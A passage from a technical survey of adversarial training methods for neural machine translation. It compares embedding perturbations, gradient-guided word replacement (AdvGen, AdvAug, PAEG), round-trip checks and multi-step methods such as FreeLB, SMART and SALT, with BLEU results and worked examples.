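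The image research also contains a counterexample. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking in networks whose training perturbations never used the true label. It attributes this to training on one-step perturbations, which curves the loss surface. Past a certain distance, moving further along the original gradient lowers the loss, so a larger attack makes the image easier to classify. If that is right, replacing the label with the model's own output doesn't remove the cause, and a one-step form of VAT could show the same effect.

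### Text without references

Because the VAT target comes from the model, a classifier can also train on unlabelled text. The gains can be large when labels are scarce. Miyato and colleagues trained on a set of small photographs, only 4,000 of them labelled, and got an error rate of 14.87% with VAT, compared with 18.56% with random perturbations.

Unlabelled data can also make a model less accurate. On short film-review snippets, with 9,596 labelled examples and 7.9 million unlabelled ones, Miyato and colleagues' text classifier had an error rate of 17.9% with ordinary training and 19.1% with VAT. Gold-label adversarial training reduced it to 16.8%, and combining that with VAT reduced it to 16.6%. The researchers suspect that the loss on unlabelled text overwhelmed the loss on the few labelled examples, so the model prioritised stable predictions over correct ones. Each training step used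 64 examples for the labelled loss and 512 for VAT.

Sato and colleagues say explicitly that they never used VAT on source sentences without reference translations; they computed both losses on the same sentence pairs. Adding such sentences to the training data would not be enough, because the decoder would have no earlier target tokens as input. The model would first have to translate each sentence and then use its own translation, including any errors, as decoder input.

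In some experiments, Sato and colleagues added training pairs made by back-translation, in which a second model translates target-language text into the source language. VAT on unlabelled input would instead use extra source-language text, so the two methods could in principle complement each other.

### Encoder, decoder or both

An encoder-decoder model has separate input embeddings for the encoder and the decoder, and the same one-step formula can perturb either set. Perturbing the encoder embeddings trains the model to translate correctly when its representation of the source text is slightly off. Perturbing the decoder embeddings trains it to continue a translation correctly when its representation of the translation so far is slightly wrong.

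The decoder needs perturbation because under teacher forcing it never receives its own mistakes as input. Takase and Kiyono explain that scheduled sampling addresses the same problem by replacing some of the decoder's input tokens with the model's own predictions during training. Shifting the embeddings slightly is a milder change, since they stay close to those of the correct words. Cheng and colleagues regard changes to the decoder's input as a defence against errors in the source, because a decoder that tolerates errors in its own input should also recover better when the encoder misrepresents a word. Their method replaces words instead of shifting embeddings.

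The output embeddings can also be perturbed, and Wang and colleagues show that this makes training push the embeddings of different words apart. This happens because, if two words' embeddings lie within ε of each other, the perturbation can always lower the correct word's score to its neighbour's or below, so the model can never clearly prefer the correct word, whatever the context.

### The experiments of Sato and colleagues

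Sato and colleagues trained on transcribed and translated talks from the IWSLT 2016 evaluation campaign, with 189,318 sentence pairs for German and English and 208,323 for French and English. They removed sentences of more than 50 words and split rare words into smaller units. They trained a Transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, with λ = ε = 1 throughout and five runs per setting. The test sets, from 2013 and 2014, have about 1,000 to 1,300 sentences each. The average BLEU scores for English to German were:

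| Perturbed embeddings | Loss | LSTM, 2013 | LSTM, 2014 | Transformer, 2013 | Transformer, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.73 | 23.98 | 29.15 | 25.19 |
| Encoder | Gold-label | 28.73 | 24.90 | 29.04 | 25.16 |
| Encoder | VAT | 29.03 | 24.75 | 29.95 | 26.00 |
| Decoder | Gold-label | 27.44 | 23.71 | 28.95 | 25.75 |
| Decoder | VAT | 27.49 | 23.20 | 29.62 | 25.88 |
| Both | Gold-label | 28.47 | 24.78 | 29.61 | 25.78 |
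| Both | VAT | 29.47 | 24.92 | 30.13 | 26.06 |

VAT on both sides gave the highest score in every column. The results don't fully support the paper's broader claims that perturbing both sides consistently beat perturbing one, and that VAT was consistently better than the gold-label loss. With the gold-label loss, the LSTM did better on both test sets when only the encoder's embeddings were perturbed. VAT beat the gold-label loss in ten of the twelve direct comparisons, and both exceptions were LSTM results on the 2014 test set. Perturbing only the decoder made the LSTM worse with either loss, and by more with VAT on the 2014 set. Label leaking can't explain that larger drop, since VAT should suffer less from it.

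In the Transformer, gold-label perturbation of one side lowered the score slightly in three of four cases, while VAT raised it wherever Sato and colleagues applied it. The paper reports averages but not the spread between runs, so it's hard to tell whether gaps as small as 26.00 against 26.06 reflect a real difference. The gain of almost a full point from VAT on both sides is easier to believe because similar gains appeared in the other language pairs.

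For those, Sato and colleagues perturbed both sides and added two variations: back-translated news text, and VAT together with the gold-label loss. The table gives the Transformer's BLEU on the 2013 and 2014 test sets.

| Training | German to English | French to English | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.22 / 30.19 | 38.87 / 37.20 | 29.15 / 25.19 | 40.43 / 37.90 |
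| VAT | 35.06 / 31.10 | 40.09 / 37.89 | 30.13 / 26.06 | 41.13 / 38.64 |
| VAT and gold-label | 35.50 / 30.88 | 40.26 / 38.44 | 30.04 / 26.33 | 41.67 / 38.72 |
| Back-translation | 35.44 / 31.08 | 40.44 / 38.42 | 30.73 / 26.02 | 41.74 / 39.03 |
| Back-translation, VAT | 36.43 / 32.53 | 41.29 / 39.76 | 31.99 / 27.20 | 43.41 / 40.15 |
| Back-translation, VAT and gold-label | 36.49 / 32.39 | 41.56 / 39.64 | 31.29 / 27.05 | 42.61 / 39.95 |

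VAT raised all eight scores, by 0.69 to 1.22 points without back-translation and by 0.85 to 1.67 with it. Adding the gold-label loss to VAT did not help consistently. Without back-translation, it improved six of the eight scores and raised the average over all eight by 0.22 points. With back-translation, it lowered six scores and reduced the average by 0.22. Someone choosing a single setting from these results would take VAT alone, applied to both sides. Results were also mixed for the text classifiers of Miyato and colleagues, where the combination had the lowest error on product reviews and news topics but did worse than VAT alone on full-length film reviews.

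It's a little surprising that VAT helped more once the training data had grown. Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean photographs by about 0.8 points, and suggested that it helps when a model overfits a small labelled dataset and hurts when data are plentiful. But back-translated sentences are noisy, so a regulariser may help more with them than with the same number of human translations. On 4.5 million real English-German pairs, Zuo and colleagues still measured a gain from 28.4 to 29.1 with the KL loss, similar to their smallest gain on the small datasets.

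These BLEU scores measure quality on clean input only. Sato and colleagues also print a few translations to show that VAT improves the wording, but these compare a model trained with both VAT and back-translation against one trained with neither. For a German sentence asking who in the room has a mobile phone with them, the first model's translation ended in "a cell phone with me" and the second's in "a cell phone in it".

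## Replacing words instead of shifting embeddings

Token-level adversarial replacement uses the gradient to swap some words in a sentence for other real words that raise the loss. The best-known version for translation is AdvGen (2019). Yong Cheng is the first author of the AdvGen paper and of the papers on two related methods, adversarial stability training (2018) and AdvAug (2020).

### A discriminator as the adversary

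In adversarial stability training, the adversary is a discriminator, a small extra network that classifies the encoder's output vectors as coming from a clean sentence or an altered copy. Cheng and colleagues trained the discriminator to classify correctly and the encoder to make it fail, by reversing the sign of the discriminator's gradient before passing it back to the encoder. The total loss is the equally weighted sum of the ordinary loss on the clean pair, the loss on the altered source with the same reference, and the discriminator's loss.

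The copies are altered at random. One variant adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the embeddings. The other replaces a fifth of the words, drawing each new word with a probability proportional to $e^{\cos}$, where cos is the cosine between the new and old words' embeddings. This formula hardly favours words of similar meaning, though it is meant to. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so even a perfect synonym is at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the least similar word, and would almost never be drawn from a vocabulary of 30,000. Unless the program used a formula that favours similar words more strongly than the printed one, the replacements are close to uniformly random.

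Training on replaced words improved translation of clean input more than the discriminator did. On the Chinese-English validation set, BLEU was 41.38 with ordinary training, 42.93 with the altered sentences added and 43.57 with the discriminator as well. Over five test sets, the full method gained an average of 1.86 points with replaced words and 2.59 with Gaussian noise. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68, close to the log 2 = 0.69 of a classifier that can only guess, so the encoder learned to represent clean and altered sentences in ways the discriminator could barely tell apart.

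### How AdvGen picks a word

AdvGen uses the gradient to choose the replacement. For a source sentence x with reference y, one training step goes like this:

1. The program computes the clean loss and its gradient $g_i$ at each source embedding, as it would for a gold-label embedding shift.
2. It samples some source positions at random, usually 25% of them.
3. At each sampled position, a bidirectional language model, which predicts a word from the words on both sides, proposes the ten likeliest words. The program removes the original word if it is among them.
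4. From this list $V_i$ the program takes the word that lies most nearly in the direction of the gradient:

$$x_i' = \arg\max_{w \in V_i} \cos\big(e(w) - e(x_i),\; g_i\big).$$

5. It repeats the procedure for the decoder's input, using the loss that the altered source x′ produces. This gives an altered decoder input z′.
6. The model reads x′ and z′ and learns to produce the unaltered reference y.

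The program makes all the swaps on one side at once, and computes each as if the other words stayed the same.

On the decoder side, AdvGen chooses candidates (step 3) and positions (step 2) differently. It takes the candidates from an equal mixture of the predictions of a target-language model and the translation model itself. It samples positions using attention, the weights that record how strongly each output token draws on each source word, so it mostly alters tokens that correspond to replaced source words. For example, if one source word has changed and four output tokens give it attention weights of 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, AdvGen samples those tokens with probabilities of 0.08, 0.67, 0.17 and 0.08. In most of the experiments, it altered half of the decoder's input tokens.

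*PAEG* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence about family violence, which says that the victim may ask the police for help. AdvGen changed "violence" to "abuse" and "ask" to "require" in both the Chinese source and the English decoder input. The model must still output "violence" and then continue as the reference does, even though the decoder reads "abuse" as the preceding word.

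The cosine in step 4 measures only direction, so AdvGen can miss the most harmful word. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0), and candidates A and B differ from the original embedding by (0.5, 0.1) and (2, 2). The cosines are 0.98 for A and 0.71 for B, so AdvGen picks A. But the linear approximation puts the rise in loss at the dot product of difference and gradient, which is 0.5 for A and 2 for B, so the min-max objective would call for B. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, rank candidates by the dot product instead. The linear approximation is unreliable for a jump as long as B's, but the cosine doesn't solve this problem because it ignores length, and a candidate that differs from the original by (50, 10) would tie with A. Michel and colleagues deal with long jumps more directly, by allowing only a word's ten nearest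 neighbours as replacements.

With so few candidates, the swap can't follow the gradient closely either. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between the gradient and an unrelated direction has a standard deviation of about 0.044, so the best of ten unrelated words would average only about 0.07. Real embeddings are not random, so the true figure may be higher, but most of the movement is probably still perpendicular to the gradient. If every candidate would move the embedding against the gradient, AdvGen still picks the one with the highest cosine, and the estimated loss falls.

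The training objective has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{robust}} + L_{\text{lm}}^{\text{source}} + L_{\text{lm}}^{\text{target}}, \qquad L_{\text{robust}} = -\log P(y \mid x', z'; \theta).$$

The last two are the losses of the language models that propose the candidates. Each model is pre-trained on one side of the parallel data and keeps training during translation training. Both share their word embeddings with the translation model, so their losses also affect how well it translates. As with embedding shifts, the program treats the chosen words as constants during the update.

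### Clean quality and where the gain comes from

Cheng and colleagues trained a base Transformer on 1.2 million Chinese-English sentence pairs. AdvGen raised its BLEU by an average of 2.25 points over six test sets, and by 2.80 on the set with the largest gain. One of the six was the validation set they used to tune the settings; without it the average gain is 2.23. From English to German, with 4.5 million pairs, AdvGen raised BLEU from 27.30 to 28.34 for the base model and from 28.40 to 30.01 for the big model. It also held up better than competing methods when Cheng and colleagues replaced words in the test sentences.

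They ran several other methods on the same Chinese-English data. The table gives averages over the five test sets.

| Training of the base Transformer | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.75 |
| Gold-label shifts of the source embeddings | 43.56 |
| Word dropout | 43.57 |
| Stability training with Gaussian noise | 43.61 |
| Random replacement in source and target | 43.87 |
| Stability training with replaced words | 43.95 |
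| Back-translation of 1.2 million extra English sentences | 44.87 |
| AdvGen | 44.98 |
| AdvGen and back-translation | 46.55 |

AdvGen did about as well as back-translation without needing the extra text, and the gains from the two methods were largely additive. Cheng and colleagues say it beat the embedding shifts because continuous perturbations "can be absorbed quickly", but they don't measure this. The explanation is plausible because a model can flatten its loss near each embedding, or lengthen its embeddings so that a fixed ε matters less. Word replacements are harder to absorb this way because the model has to represent the distances between words. But the embedding shifts affected only the source, while AdvGen also alters the decoder's input, so the two methods differ in more than the type of perturbation.

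Their ablation on the validation set helps to separate these effects:

| Added to the clean loss | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.59 |
| Language-model losses | 45.08 |
| Language-model losses, source replacement | 45.23 |
| Language-model losses, target replacement | 46.26 |
| Source and target replacement, no language-model losses | 46.61 |
| All of these | 46.95 |

Leaving out target replacement costs 1.72 points, source replacement 0.69 and the language-model losses 0.34. (The paper's text puts the cost of leaving out target replacement at 1.87, but in its table that is the gap between the full method and the language-model losses alone.)

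Replacing source words alone raises the score to 45.23, only 0.15 above training with just the language-model losses. Shifting the source embeddings using gold labels reached 45.11 on the same set, so the two methods perform about equally on the source side. Swapping words does better when both sides change. *AdvAug* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports 46.61 for AdvGen's swaps without the language-model losses, compared with 45.75 for the method of Sato and colleagues, which shifts the embeddings on both sides.

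Most of AdvGen's gain therefore comes from the decoder. Replacing target words gained 1.18 points even when the source was unaltered and the program picked decoder positions at random. Cheng and colleagues describe target replacement as a defence against errors caused by an altered source, but that does not explain this gain. A simpler explanation is that the decoder learns to carry on after a wrong word, which it never has to do under teacher forcing.

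Replacing too many source words lowers BLEU. When AdvGen replaced half of them and left the decoder input unchanged, BLEU was 44.25, lower than with ordinary training. The replacement rate mattered much less on the decoder side. With the source unchanged, BLEU stayed between 46.14 and 46.26 whether AdvGen replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the decoder input.

Later comparisons found smaller gains. In the AdvAug paper, the ordinary Transformer averages 43.26 on the five test sets instead of 42.75, while AdvGen's scores are the same as in 2019, so AdvGen's lead falls from 2.23 points to 1.72. Wan and colleagues reimplemented AdvGen and gained 1.51 points on Chinese-English translation and 1.05 on a small German-English dataset. Their English-German score for AdvGen, 30.01, matches the original paper's, so they probably took it from there.

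Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant (2021), in *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation*, failed to reproduce the English-German result even after exchanging details with the author. Their version of AdvGen did work on the small German-English dataset, where it scored 34.9, compared with 33.5 for ordinary training and 34.0 for random augmentation.

They also point out a missing control for batch size. Adversarial training adds an altered copy of each sentence to the batch, doubling its size, and a larger batch can improve a model by itself. From English to German, doubling the batch raised an ordinary Transformer from 26.1 to 26.7. Their own method, in which a language model learns to propose harmful replacements, scored 26.8. With a larger vocabulary, however, doubling the batch added only 0.1. Part of AdvGen's gain may come from the larger batch, but these results are too uneven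 to say how much.

### Mixing two altered sentences

AdvAug starts from the complaint that AdvGen's sentences are unnatural. For each training pair, the program runs AdvGen twice and gets two altered versions, x′ and x″. It then mixes their embeddings position by position:

$$\tilde e_i = m \, e(x_i') + (1 - m) \, e(x_i'').$$

It does the same with the two altered decoder inputs. The weight m comes from a Beta(8, 8) distribution, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.12, so the result is usually close to a plain average. As in virtual adversarial training, the target is the model's own output for the clean pair, computed with a constant copy of the parameters.

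If AdvGen independently alters a quarter of the source positions each time, then 6% of positions carry a replacement in both versions and 38% in only one. In that 38%, the mixed embedding lies roughly halfway between the original word and a replacement. AdvAug therefore partly shifts embeddings too, but towards real words and by distances that depend on the vocabulary rather than on ε.

AdvAug also mixes the embeddings of different sentence pairs in a batch, along with their target probabilities. This idea comes from mixup, a technique for training image classifiers. The table gives the average BLEU on the five Chinese-English test sets and the BLEU on the English-German test set. All results use the base Transformer.

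| Training | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.26 | 27.30 |
| AdvGen | 44.98 | 28.34 |
| Mixing different sentence pairs | 44.91 | 28.58 |
| Mixing two altered versions of one pair | 46.73 | – |
| Both kinds of mixing | 47.07 | 29.57 |

Mixing altered versions of the same sentence brought most of the Chinese-English gain. When Cheng and colleagues trained on two altered versions without mixing them, they saw no improvement over AdvGen, which suggests that the mixing matters. But AdvAug also uses the model's own output as the target and gradually restricts the adversarial loss to the sentences that are hardest for the model. The paper has no scores showing how much each change contributes.

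### When a swap changes the meaning

All these methods assume that the altered sentence still has the same translation. That is fairly safe for a small embedding shift, but replacing a word can easily change the correct translation. Cheng and colleagues showed in 2019 how fragile a Transformer is by changing "he" to "she" in a sentence, a change that a good translation should reflect. Training on the altered sentence with the old reference would teach the model to translate "she" as "he".

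AdvGen relies mainly on its candidate list to avoid changing a sentence's meaning, but this protection is limited. A language model proposes words that fit the context, and words with opposite meanings often fit equally well. For example, both "supported" and "rejected" are likely in "the minister ___ the plan". The decoder-side list is probably safer, because the translation model conditions on the source sentence and will tend to propose words that could translate it.

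Swapping single words can also break up phrases, as when "hot dog" becomes "warm dog", an example from Wan and colleagues. Their method, PAEG, replaces whole phrases and keeps only candidates that occur in a phrase dictionary, so "hot dog" can become "sausage rolls". It also chooses which words to replace by the size of their gradients instead of at random. On Chinese to English it averaged 43.46, compared with 42.60 for their version of AdvGen. They credit 1.28 points to phrase replacement, but the version without it seems to have picked words from the candidate list at random, so that figure probably includes the benefit of using the gradient.

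Michel and colleagues turned the assumption into a test. They measure s, the similarity of the altered source to the original, and d, the relative drop in the translation's similarity to the reference. An attack succeeds only if s + d > 1, meaning that it has damaged the translation more than the source. For similarity they use chrF, which compares runs of characters and agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did. With a French-English Transformer and three swaps per sentence, the results were:

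| Allowed replacements | Similarity of source (s) | Drop in translation (d) | s + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Swapped letters within the word | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.06 |

By this measure, swapping in words with nearby embeddings harmed the source more than the translation. The measure overstates the harm a little, because it counts even a perfect synonym as damage if the spelling differs. But the examples suggest the problem is real. In the French for "Why do this?", the nearest-neighbour rule replaced "why" with a word that means "interrogate".

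They also measured how training on such pairs affects recurrent networks. When a French-English model was trained only on altered sentences, with any word allowed as a replacement, its BLEU on clean text fell from 35.28 to 33.96. With swapped letters, which leave the meaning readable, it scored 35.33. The drop almost disappeared when clean sentences received half the weight, with the model trained on unrestricted replacements scoring 35.25. The pattern was the same for German and Czech. AdvGen's objective always includes the clean loss, which may be why it can improve quality on clean text despite some wrong training pairs.

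### Using a backward model as a check

A model that translates in the opposite direction can help preserve the meaning. Tan, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly-Trained Adversarial Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, make a forward and a backward model share the embeddings of the source language. They update only these embeddings, raising the forward model's loss while keeping the backward model's loss low. In one Chinese-English test, 20 epochs of this cut the forward model's BLEU from 22.8 to 0.3, while the backward model's fell only from 36.0 to 33.5.

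The program then alters 30% of the tokens in each sentence. It deletes a fifth of these and replaces each of the others with the word whose original embedding is closest to the token's updated one. The forward model trains on the altered sentences. The backward model's good score shows that the shared embeddings still work for it as a whole, but it doesn't guarantee that each replacement means the same as the original word, and it doesn't protect against deletions that change the meaning.

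Tan and colleagues tested the method on artificial noise by replacing 30% of the tokens in the Chinese test set with nearest neighbours. The pre-trained model lost 25% of its BLEU, and a model with further training on clean text lost 21%. Further training on plain nearest-neighbour replacements, without the attack on the embeddings, cut the loss to 15%, and the full method cut it to 12%. Plain replacement therefore accounted for two thirds of the improvement over clean further training, though it had an advantage because the test noise was produced in the same way. From French to English the losses were much closer together, at 50%, 49%, 46% and 45% in the same order.

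Another approach allows word replacements to change a sentence's meaning and tests whether the new sentence is translated badly. A 2021 method by Zhang and others translates a sentence into the target language and back, then uses BLEU to compare the result with the sentence it started from. An altered sentence counts as adversarial if its score is lower than the original sentence's by more than a threshold, measured as a relative drop. If the original scores 0.6 and the altered version 0.3, the relative drop is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.5. Each sentence is compared only with its own round-trip translation, so the method needs no reference translation and still works when the replacement changes the meaning.

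However, the backward model may have caused the drop. In *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022) give an example where "huge" was replaced with "light". The forward model translated the new sentence well, but the backward model garbled that translation. They therefore add a second round trip that starts from the forward model's translation, and keep an example only if this trip goes well. In that case, the backward model can evidently handle the text, so the forward model must have caused the original drop.

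Lai and colleagues also change the reference to match the altered source. Their program finds the target phrase that corresponds to the replaced source phrase, and a language model uses both sentences to fill in a new one. When the Chinese word for "support" became "oppose", the English reference changed to "oppose" as well. This keeps the reference correct even when a replacement changes the source's meaning, provided that the language model fills the gap correctly.

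The gains on clean text were modest. Average BLEU on the Chinese-English test sets was 42.72 with ordinary training, 43.06 with one round trip and 43.48 with two. Replacing random phrases, also with matching changes to the reference, already reached 43.12. The second round trip helped more on an English-French test of noisy real-world text, where BLEU was 35.02 with ordinary training, 35.73 with one round trip and 36.36 with two.

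### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on robustness mostly concerns general-purpose language models. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists gradient-guided word substitution as an early approach. It also describes a hybrid that perturbs the embeddings freely and then uses a language model to turn them back into real words, which would avoid AdvGen's restriction to a short list of candidate words.

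*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that adversarial training strengthens a model against the kinds of attack it was trained on. It also finds that adding perturbed copies of training examples noticeably improves robustness to natural variation, with little downside. This fits the results of Tan and colleagues, who got most of their gain from the simple rule.

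*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combines several kinds of adversarial training for models that rank search results or grade answers, and tests whether the protection extends to attacks the training didn't target. None of these three works tests translation, so they don't show whether AdvGen's gains would recur in a current system, whose training text is far more varied than that of a Transformer trained on 1.2 million sentence pairs.

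## Setting the strength of the perturbation and the number of steps

The one-step formula uses a single gradient to choose a direction and then moves the embeddings by the full perturbation strength ε. A search with several ascent steps can find more harmful perturbations within the same limit. But training on very harmful perturbations may make the model worse at translating ordinary text, so using more steps doesn't always improve it.

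### Projected gradient ascent

The usual multi-step search is projected gradient ascent, which Mądry and colleagues used for images. It starts from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$ and repeats one update K times:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(\delta_t + \eta \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, e(x) + \delta_t, y).$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at the embeddings after t steps, and η is the step size. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ shortens the perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

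Suppose that shifting two embedding entries by u and w raises the loss by u + 0.2w + 2uw, and that ε is 1. At the clean input the gradient is (1, 0.2), so the one-step formula moves almost entirely along the first entry. It does not account for the product term, which makes the loss rise more when both entries move. Three steps with η = 0.5, starting from zero for simplicity, raise the loss more than the single step.

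| Search | Perturbation | Length | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of length 1 | (0.98, 0.20) | 1 | 1.40 |
| Step 1 of 3 | (0.49, 0.10) | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Step 2 of 3 | (0.85, 0.45) | 0.96 | 1.70 |
| Step 3 of 3, after projection | (0.83, 0.56) | 1 | 1.87 |

The largest possible rise is 1.88. The third step reaches (1.20, 0.80), which has length 1.44, before the projection shortens it to the limit.

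The step size η matters as much as ε. If Kη is much smaller than ε and the random start is also short, the search never reaches the limit, so changing ε has no effect.

The main reason to take few ascent steps is that each needs its own forward and backward pass. More steps may be worthwhile if the aim is robustness. Zhu and colleagues point to work on image classifiers in which training with few steps left the loss surface so irregular that stronger attacks succeeded.

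### FreeLB: reusing the gradients of the search

Plain projected gradient ascent trains the model only on the final perturbation. But a backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also supply the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", collects these gradients:

1. Draw a random $\delta_0$, with each entry between −ε and ε divided by the square root of the number of entries. Its length is about 0.58ε.
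2. Run the model on the perturbed embeddings and compute the gradients for the parameters and for the perturbation.
3. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move the perturbation by η along its own gradient and shorten it to ε if necessary.
5. Go through steps 2 to 4 K times in all, then update the parameters once with the total.

The update therefore averages over K differently perturbed copies of each sentence, as if the batch were K times as large. The method still needs K forward and backward passes, and is "free" only in that they yield K parameter gradients instead of one.

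FreeAT, an earlier method for images, saves more computation by updating the parameters after every ascent step, but each perturbation then comes from the gradient of the model before its latest update. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, it scored 68.0 with ordinary training, 68.8 with FreeAT, 69.7 with plain projected ascent and 71.1 with FreeLB. On RTE the order was the same, with scores of 86.6, 86.7, 87.4 and 88.1, but the gaps are about the size of the variation between runs.

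FreeLB trains on smaller perturbations than its settings suggest, because no forward or backward pass follows the last ascent step and its result is never used. Zhu and colleagues used two ascent steps (K = 2) on four of their eight main tests, so half of each update came from the random starting perturbation and half from that perturbation after one step. On RTE they used K = 3, a limit of ε = 0.15 and a step size of η = 0.03. A random start is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the three perturbations the model trained on were typically about 0.09, 0.09 and 0.11 long, all below the limit.

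### SMART's smoothness term

*SMART* adds a term to the ordinary loss that measures how much the output can change when the embeddings move a little:

$$\lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, \delta)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, \delta) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

The subscript ∞ means that ε limits each entry of the perturbation separately, not its total length. One training step goes like this:

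1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every embedding entry.
2. Compute the two-way divergence between the outputs for the clean and the noisy embeddings, and its gradient for the noisy ones.
3. Divide the gradient by its largest entry, move the embeddings by 0.001 times the result, and cut every entry's total shift back to at most ε = 0.00001.
4. Update the parameters to lower the ordinary loss plus the divergence at the new perturbation, with λ set to 1, 3 or 5. A further penalty keeps the outputs close to those of a moving average of earlier parameters.

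The step in item 3 is a hundred times as large as the limit, so almost every entry ends up at exactly +ε or −ε. The result is close to the sign-based perturbation that Goodfellow and colleagues used on images.

The perturbation is also extremely small. For 25 tokens with 768 entries each, its total length is at most 0.0014, compared with limits of 0.15 to 0.6 in Zhu and colleagues' main tests. A KL loss grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so the smoothness term should be close to zero unless the outputs curve very sharply.

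The ablation results are a little puzzling. On MNLI, a large test of the same kind as RTE, accuracy was 84.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 85.6% with the full method and 84.8% without the smoothness term, so that term accounted for most of the gain. On RTE the same three figures were 63.5%, 71.2% and 70.8%, and dropping the penalty on parameter movement instead left accuracy at 71.2%. Each part by itself therefore produced nearly the whole gain on RTE. Either the two parts have the same effect on a small dataset, or some of the gain comes from something all versions of the method share, such as the tuning of the learning rate.

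### SALT: anticipating the next perturbation

FreeLB and SMART treat the perturbation as a constant during the parameter update. Zuo and colleagues instead include its dependence on the parameters, in a method they call SALT (Stackelberg adversarial regularisation). The name refers to the Stackelberg game in economics, in which one firm moves first and chooses its move knowing how its competitor will respond.

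Write D(δ, θ) for the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs, and $\delta_K(\theta)$ for the perturbation that K ascent steps produce from a given random start. The gradient of the full objective is

$$\nabla_\theta L + \lambda \frac{\partial D}{\partial \theta} + \lambda \left(\frac{d\delta_K}{d\theta}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial D}{\partial \delta}.$$

Ordinary virtual adversarial training uses only the first two terms. The third describes how a change in the parameters would change the perturbation, and through it the loss.

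With a single ascent step and no projection, $\delta_1 = \delta_0 + \eta \, \partial D / \partial \delta$, where the derivative is taken at $\delta_0$. Differentiating this with respect to θ gives a matrix of second derivatives:

$$\frac{d\delta_1}{d\theta} = \eta \frac{\partial^2 D}{\partial \delta \, \partial \theta}.$$

The matrix has one row for every embedding entry in the sentence and one column for every parameter. For 25 tokens with 512 entries each and a model with tens of millions of parameters, that is hundreds of billions of numbers. As with the Hessian in VAT, the update needs only the matrix's product with a vector, here $v = \partial D / \partial \delta$ at $\delta_1$, and finite differences supply this Hessian-vector product. Move the starting perturbation a small distance h along v and then the same distance backwards, compute the ordinary parameter gradient at both points,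 and subtract:

$$\left(\frac{\partial^2 D}{\partial \delta \, \partial \theta}\right)^{\top} v \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta D(\delta_0 + hv, \theta) - \nabla_\theta D(\delta_0 - hv, \theta)}{2h}.$$

That requires two extra backward passes and no large matrix. With more ascent steps, the derivative of each step feeds into the next. Zuo and colleagues' code uses a library that differentiates through the steps automatically.

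An example with one parameter and one embedding entry shows the size of the effect. Let D = ½θ²δ², with θ = 1, δ₀ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and λ = 1. The ascent step gives δ₁ = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, and the usual gradient is θδ₁² = 0.0225. For the extra term, v = θ²δ₁ = 0.15. With h = 0.1, the two shifted points δ₀ ± hv are 0.115 and 0.085, where the parameter gradients are 0.013225 and 0.007225. Their difference divided by 2h = 0.2 is 0.03, and multiplying by η gives 0.015. The full gradient is therefore 0.0375, two thirds larger than the usual one.

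In this example the extra term pushes θ down harder, because a smaller θ reduces the damage from the current perturbation and makes the next one shorter. The formula alone doesn't guarantee that perturbations stay weak enough for the model to fit clean data, so the argument for SALT depends on its results.

### SALT's translation results

Zuo and colleagues trained Transformers on three small datasets and one large one, perturbing both the encoder and decoder embeddings. They averaged the scores for the small datasets over three runs.

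| Training | English to Vietnamese (133,000 pairs) | German to English (161,000) | French to English (224,000) | English to German (4.5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Gold-label | 31.0 | 34.8 | 38.8 | – |
| FreeAT | 31.0 | 35.2 | 38.6 | 29.0 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 29.0 |
| SMART | 31.5 | 35.5 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| SALT | 32.8 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 29.6 |

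SALT gained 2.5, 2.1, 1.5 and 1.2 points over ordinary training, so the gain shrank as the training data grew, though the languages and model size also changed between columns. FreeLB and SMART were never more than 0.2 points apart, which suggests that reusing the gradients of the search and penalising the divergence are about equally good for translation. SALT beat the better of the two by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

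Zuo and colleagues reimplemented the competing methods themselves, and several came from other tasks. FreeAT was designed for images, FreeLB for language understanding, and SMART for fine-tuning pre-trained models, whereas these translation models were trained from scratch. The table therefore doesn't show how well the original developers could have tuned their methods. The gold-label baseline follows Sato and colleagues, but their best setting was VAT on both sides, and the closest method to that in this comparison is SMART. The ordinary English-German score is identical to the 28.4 that Cheng and colleagues list for the big Transformer, so it may be a published figure rather than a new run, although Zuo and colleagues describe all the baselines as reimplementations.

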